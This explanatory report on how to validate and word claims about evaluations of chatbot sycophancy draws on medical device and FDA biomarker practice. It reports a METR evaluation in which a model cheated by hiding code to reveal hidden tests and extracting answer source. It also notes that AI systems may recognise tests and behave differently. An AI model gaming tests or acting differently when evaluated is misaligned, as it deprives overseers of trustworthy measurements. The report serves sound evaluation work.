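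Confidentiality is a stronger objection when reviewers need deep access. Charnock and colleagues warn that reviewers who can examine a model's safeguards might learn how to bypass them, and that those who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. The paper proposes non-disclosure agreements, limited accounts, records of what reviewers do, and interfaces that allow some analysis of a model's internals without handing over the model. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute tried secure computing environments that protect both sides' information, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

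Most of these dangers are much smaller in a review of unwarranted agreement, because the reviewer can work from saved replies. Names and account details would first need to be removed from real customers' conversations. NTIA also notes that trade secrets may make an evaluation difficult to replicate, which is a disadvantage for readers. A developer can partly make up for this by letting a second reviewer repeat the work under the same confidentiality terms.

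External reviewers can leak their own test items, because sending hidden test messages through the developer's ordinary service gives the developer a copy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test messages and replies without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive material that can help show whether a model was trained on the test.

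Neither measure can undo a leak, so the reviewer should hold back some messages. If the system's rate of unwarranted agreement later falls on the messages it has already received but stays the same on those held back, the reviewer should stop using the first set.

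## Choose the wording the evidence supports and decide when to test again

Readers learn little from the word "validated" on its own. *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* observes that people often ask whether a wearable sensor is "validated", but some mean that its makers followed quality rules and others mean that its measurements are good. A developer could similarly call a test of unwarranted agreement validated because of a crosswalk, a high kappa or a year of helpline data.

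### Four claims and the evidence for each

The table lists four claims an evaluator might make, from weakest to strongest. The figures in the sample sentences are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What readers may infer | Sentence to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped to standards | A crosswalk that names the version of each document | The standard covers this kind of behaviour; nothing follows about the scores | "Unwarranted agreement falls under 'valid and reliable' in NIST's AI RMF 1.0. This match is not evidence about our scores." |
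| Agrees with other measures | Correlations across many systems, both with a different method of measuring the behaviour and with measures of other behaviours | The scores partly reflect something the two methods share, which may be the behaviour; the true rate remains unknown | "Across 30 systems, our scores correlated at 0.60 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.79) with ratings of live conversations, and at 0.10 (−0.27 to 0.44) with refusal." |
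| Scorer checked against human labels | Independent labels for a random sample of replies; both error rates, with intervals | How often the judge errs on replies like these | "On 400 replies from several systems, our judge caught 80% of endorsements (70% to 87%) and correctly cleared 90% of other replies (86% to 93%)." |
| Validated for a stated use, population and version | Representative messages; error rates for this system; a comparison with behaviour in use; a pass mark fixed in advance | The score can support this decision, for these users and this version | "In September 2026 we validated this test, with judge version 3, for deciding whether system version 2 may answer English-language questions about accounts and fees on our helpline." |

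The claims are ordered by how much a reader may conclude from them. A stronger claim does not necessarily include the weaker ones, so a bank could validate its test for the helpline without making a crosswalk. Agreement with other measures ranks below a check against human labels because two judges can have the same flaw.

This scale is a synthesis and has no official status. Neither the AI RMF nor NIST's outline for a testing standard defines grades of this kind, and ISO/IEC 17025 only calls for a laboratory to state whether a method is fit for its intended use. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose apply to audits of companies, not to scores. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring as still nascent. Salaudeen and colleagues also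 warn that no single checklist can resolve every question of validity. Evaluators who use the labels in the table should therefore publish the evidence beside them.

### Two models from medicine

Medical researchers have more experience of tying a measurement to a stated use. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, propose three stages for evaluating digital health sensors. For a wearable device that measures walking speed, they would work as follows:

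1. In verification, engineers check the sensor's raw data on a laboratory bench, for instance by shaking it at a known acceleration.
2. In analytical validation, researchers test the device on people and compare the speed it calculates with a reference, such as a clinical timing system.
3. In clinical validation, a clinical team tests whether the speed identifies or predicts something that matters in a defined group, such as the onset of dementia in older patients.

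For unwarranted agreement, verification would check that the software sent every message with the published settings and saved each reply in full. Analytical validation would compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. The counterpart of clinical validation would test whether scores predict how often helpline customers are left misinformed. A developer with excellent labels but no data from real use would have completed only the first two stages.

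Goldsack and colleagues also warn against checking a new generation of a device only against the previous generation, because errors can compound. The same applies to judges. If each new version disagrees with its predecessor on a random 5% of replies, the fifth successor will disagree with the original on about 20%. Every new judge should therefore be compared directly with the human labels.

The second model comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses biomarkers (measurable signs of a biological state) for use in drug development. Each application must state a context of use, which FDA's *Context of Use* defines as a concise description of the biomarker's specified use. If the FDA qualifies the biomarker, drug developers can rely on it for a specific interpretation within that context, according to the agency's guidance on evidence. For example, they can use total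 kidney volume, with age and a measure of kidney function, to select patients for trials of treatments for an inherited kidney disease.

How much evidence FDA expects depends on the context of use. FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* suggests that applicants with little data can start with a limited context and expand it as evidence accumulates. FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists frequent faults, including statements that cover many diseases, name several uses or omit the patient population. "Our test measures sycophancy in chatbots" would be too broad and would omit the population. A better statement would be "Judge version 3 estimates how often system version 2 endorses customers' false statements in English about accounts and fees, to help decide whether to release the system on the bank's helpline."

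The closest medical parallel to a judge is AIM-NASH, an AI tool that scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. In December 2025 it became the first AI drug development tool the FDA qualified. FDA (2025) reports that scores produced with the tool's help matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' scores did. A pathologist reviews the image and accepts or rejects each score. EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, agreed an equally specific context of use, in which the tool helps a single central pathologist enroll patients in phase 2 and 3 MASH trials and evaluate the results.

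This arrangement depends on both the tool and what it measures staying the same. EMA describes the qualified tool as "locked", so nobody can modify or replace its underlying model, and major changes may require a new qualification. An evaluator can often lock a judge by keeping a fixed version of it, but cannot lock the system under test, because its developer will keep changing it. A biopsy also stays the same no matter who scores it, whereas an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently.

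Qualifying a biomarker can take considerable time and resources, which is worthwhile when many trials will use it. But a year-long validation of one chatbot version could finish after the developer has withdrawn it. Evaluators should therefore put most of their effort into what they can reuse, such as the codebook, the pool of messages and the labelling procedure. They can then label a fresh sample of replies for each version.

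### Why one pass mark does not fit every use

Goldsack and colleagues think no blanket threshold can be set for clinical validation. A tool that misses few cases may be valuable for screening, and one that raises few false alarms may be valuable for diagnosis. The right threshold for a judge also depends on what it is used for.

Suppose a courteous system endorses 10% of false claims and a blunt one endorses 13%. An evaluator can choose between two judges.

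| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, both systems | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity, courteous system | 75% | 94% |
| Specificity, blunt system | 75% | 98% |
| Kappa with correct labels, courteous and blunt | 0.24 and 0.28 | 0.73 and 0.90 |
| Reported rate, courteous system (true rate 10%) | 29.5% | 14.9% |
| Reported rate, blunt system (true rate 13%) | 30.9% | 14.1% |

A rule requiring a kappa of at least 0.60 would select judge Q, but judge Q ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Judge P ranks them correctly because its error rates are the same for both, though it would need about 18,000 messages per system for an 80% chance of a clear result. For ranking, similar error rates across systems can matter more than low ones. Trusting MLCommons' relative grades also requires error rates to be similar across systems.

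Judge Q is much better for estimating the courteous system's rate. Judge P's raw figure is almost three times the true rate. The evaluator could correct it, but with 320 labelled non-endorsements, uncertainty about judge P's specificity alone would create a margin of error of ±9.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.6 points for judge Q. An evaluator who wants a rate therefore needs precise estimates of the judge's errors on that system, which are easier to get when the judge makes few errors.

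The third use is to block a release if the rate is not clearly below 5%. Judge Q's raw verdicts are unsuitable even for this, because the judge would give a rate of about 6% for a courteous system that never endorsed a false claim. If people read every reply the judge marks, false alarms would only add reading time, but misses would still matter. To allow for misses, the bank would have to lower the earlier limit of 11 endorsements in 400 messages to 10 confirmed endorsements if the judge's sensitivity is 95%, and to 8 if it is 80%.

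The harm from a wrong decision matters too. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines model risk as a combination of the AI model's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, and the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of its examples, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks how full each vial of a drug is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. The consequence of an error is still high, but the extra measurements reduce the AI's influence, so the risk is medium.

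The draft recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models. By this reasoning, the bank should require a lower error rate from a judge that alone decides on release than from one whose results staff check against real conversations. It should base the acceptable error rate on the decision rather than on a published scale for kappa.

### When strong evidence cannot fill a gap

Weaknesses in a test can cause errors of very different sizes. Suppose the judge's mistakes could put a reported rate off by 2 percentage points, and using only messages about trivia puts it off by 11, as in the earlier example where a system scored 10% on trivia but endorsed 21% of false claims in use. Together, the errors could reach 13 points. Thousands of extra human labels might remove the judge's 2 points but would leave the other 11, which messages on the right topics would remove even with the same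 judge. Perfectly representative messages, though, would not stop a judge from scoring courtesy as agreement.

One kind of evidence can sometimes replace another if both support the same inference. Goldsack and colleagues note that evidence of clinical validity becomes more necessary when a new measure has no reference standard. If labellers can't agree on whether partial concessions count as endorsements, the bank could check whether customers who received such replies went on to pay avoidable fees. Scores that reliably predicted those fees could support a decision about the helpline despite the labellers' disagreement. They would not show that the system tends to yield to users, because poor knowledge of the bank's fees could produce the same scores.

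Under FDA's draft, a sponsor whose evidence falls short can add other evidence, test more rigorously, collect more development data, introduce controls to reduce the risk or change the modelling approach. It can also revise or abandon the intended use. An evaluator of unwarranted agreement can also publish a weaker claim. For example, a team with good human labels but no helpline data can still report its judge's error rates.

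### An evaluator that rejected its own numbers

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon and endorsed none of them (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

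| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The standard method's interval ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates, so it does not cover the uncertainty about how to treat cheating. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures could understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

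METR wrote that it did not consider any of the numbers "to represent a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and one model can depart from the trend.

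METR was similarly open about the limits of its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

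An evaluator of unwarranted agreement can be equally open about a disputed definition. For example, if the bank's limit falls between the polite system's three rates (10%, 16% and 25%), the evaluator can publish all three.

### Events that call for renewed validation

The FDA's draft recommends planning for changes, including which performance measures to monitor, how often, and what should trigger a retest. For unwarranted agreement, at least five events should each trigger a retest.

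| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Sensitivity and specificity | Run the new judge on the saved, labelled replies |
| Changed codebook | The definition, and so the meaning of older labels | Relabel a sample and recheck the judge; rescore any systems to be compared |
| New model generation | The style of replies, and so the judge's error rates; the system's ability to recognise tests | Label a random sample of the new system's replies; test it on some new messages |
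| New language | The meaning of the messages; the judge's error rates | Have fluent speakers check the messages and label replies |
| Saturated items | The test's ability to distinguish between systems | Write harder messages; run the old and new sets on the same systems |

A new judge is the easiest of these to check. Goldsack and colleagues say that a change to a sensor's algorithm requires a new analytical validation, but that researchers can use existing raw data if the hardware and its built-in software have not changed. An evaluator can likewise use saved replies to test a new judge. Suppose the new judge catches 72 of the 80 endorsements in the calibration set but wrongly marks 48 of the other 320 replies as endorsements. Its sensitivity is 90%, up from 80%, but its specificity has fallen from 90% to 85%. For the system with a true rate of 8.6%, the reported rate would rise from 16%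 to 21.4% although the system had not changed. To avoid mistaking this rise for a change in the system, the evaluator can score the same replies with both judges and correct each rate for that judge's errors.

Saved replies are less useful for a new model generation, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new models' replies. A judge that has been accurate in English may also do badly in Telugu. Goldsack and colleagues describe a similar problem with a step counter developed on healthy college athletes, which is unlikely to count accurately for someone with a walking disorder.

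Items are saturated when almost every system gets nearly the best possible score. If three systems endorse none, one and two of the 400 false claims, chance could easily explain the differences. The evaluator can run the old and new messages on the same systems to see how much harder the new set is. Faulty items can also make a test unusable, as happened with the coding benchmarks that OpenAI stopped recommending.

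Some changes may come without notice, such as when a provider updates a judge model without changing its name or customers start asking about a new kind of account. Regular checks can catch these changes, but there is no agreed schedule. Rao and colleagues, who reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, list the best monitoring frequency as an open question.

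The bank can choose a testing schedule by calculating what that schedule would detect. Suppose staff read 200 random conversations each month in which a customer makes a false statement, and investigate if the system endorses the statement in 14 or more. If the true endorsement rate stays at 4%, they will investigate needlessly in about 3% of months. If it doubles to 8%, they have a nearly 75% chance of noticing in the first month and about a 93% chance within two months.

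During a retest, the evaluator can keep publishing the earlier claim with its date and version numbers. For a new version, the accurate wording would be "We validated this test for system version 2 in September 2026 and have not yet checked it for version 3."
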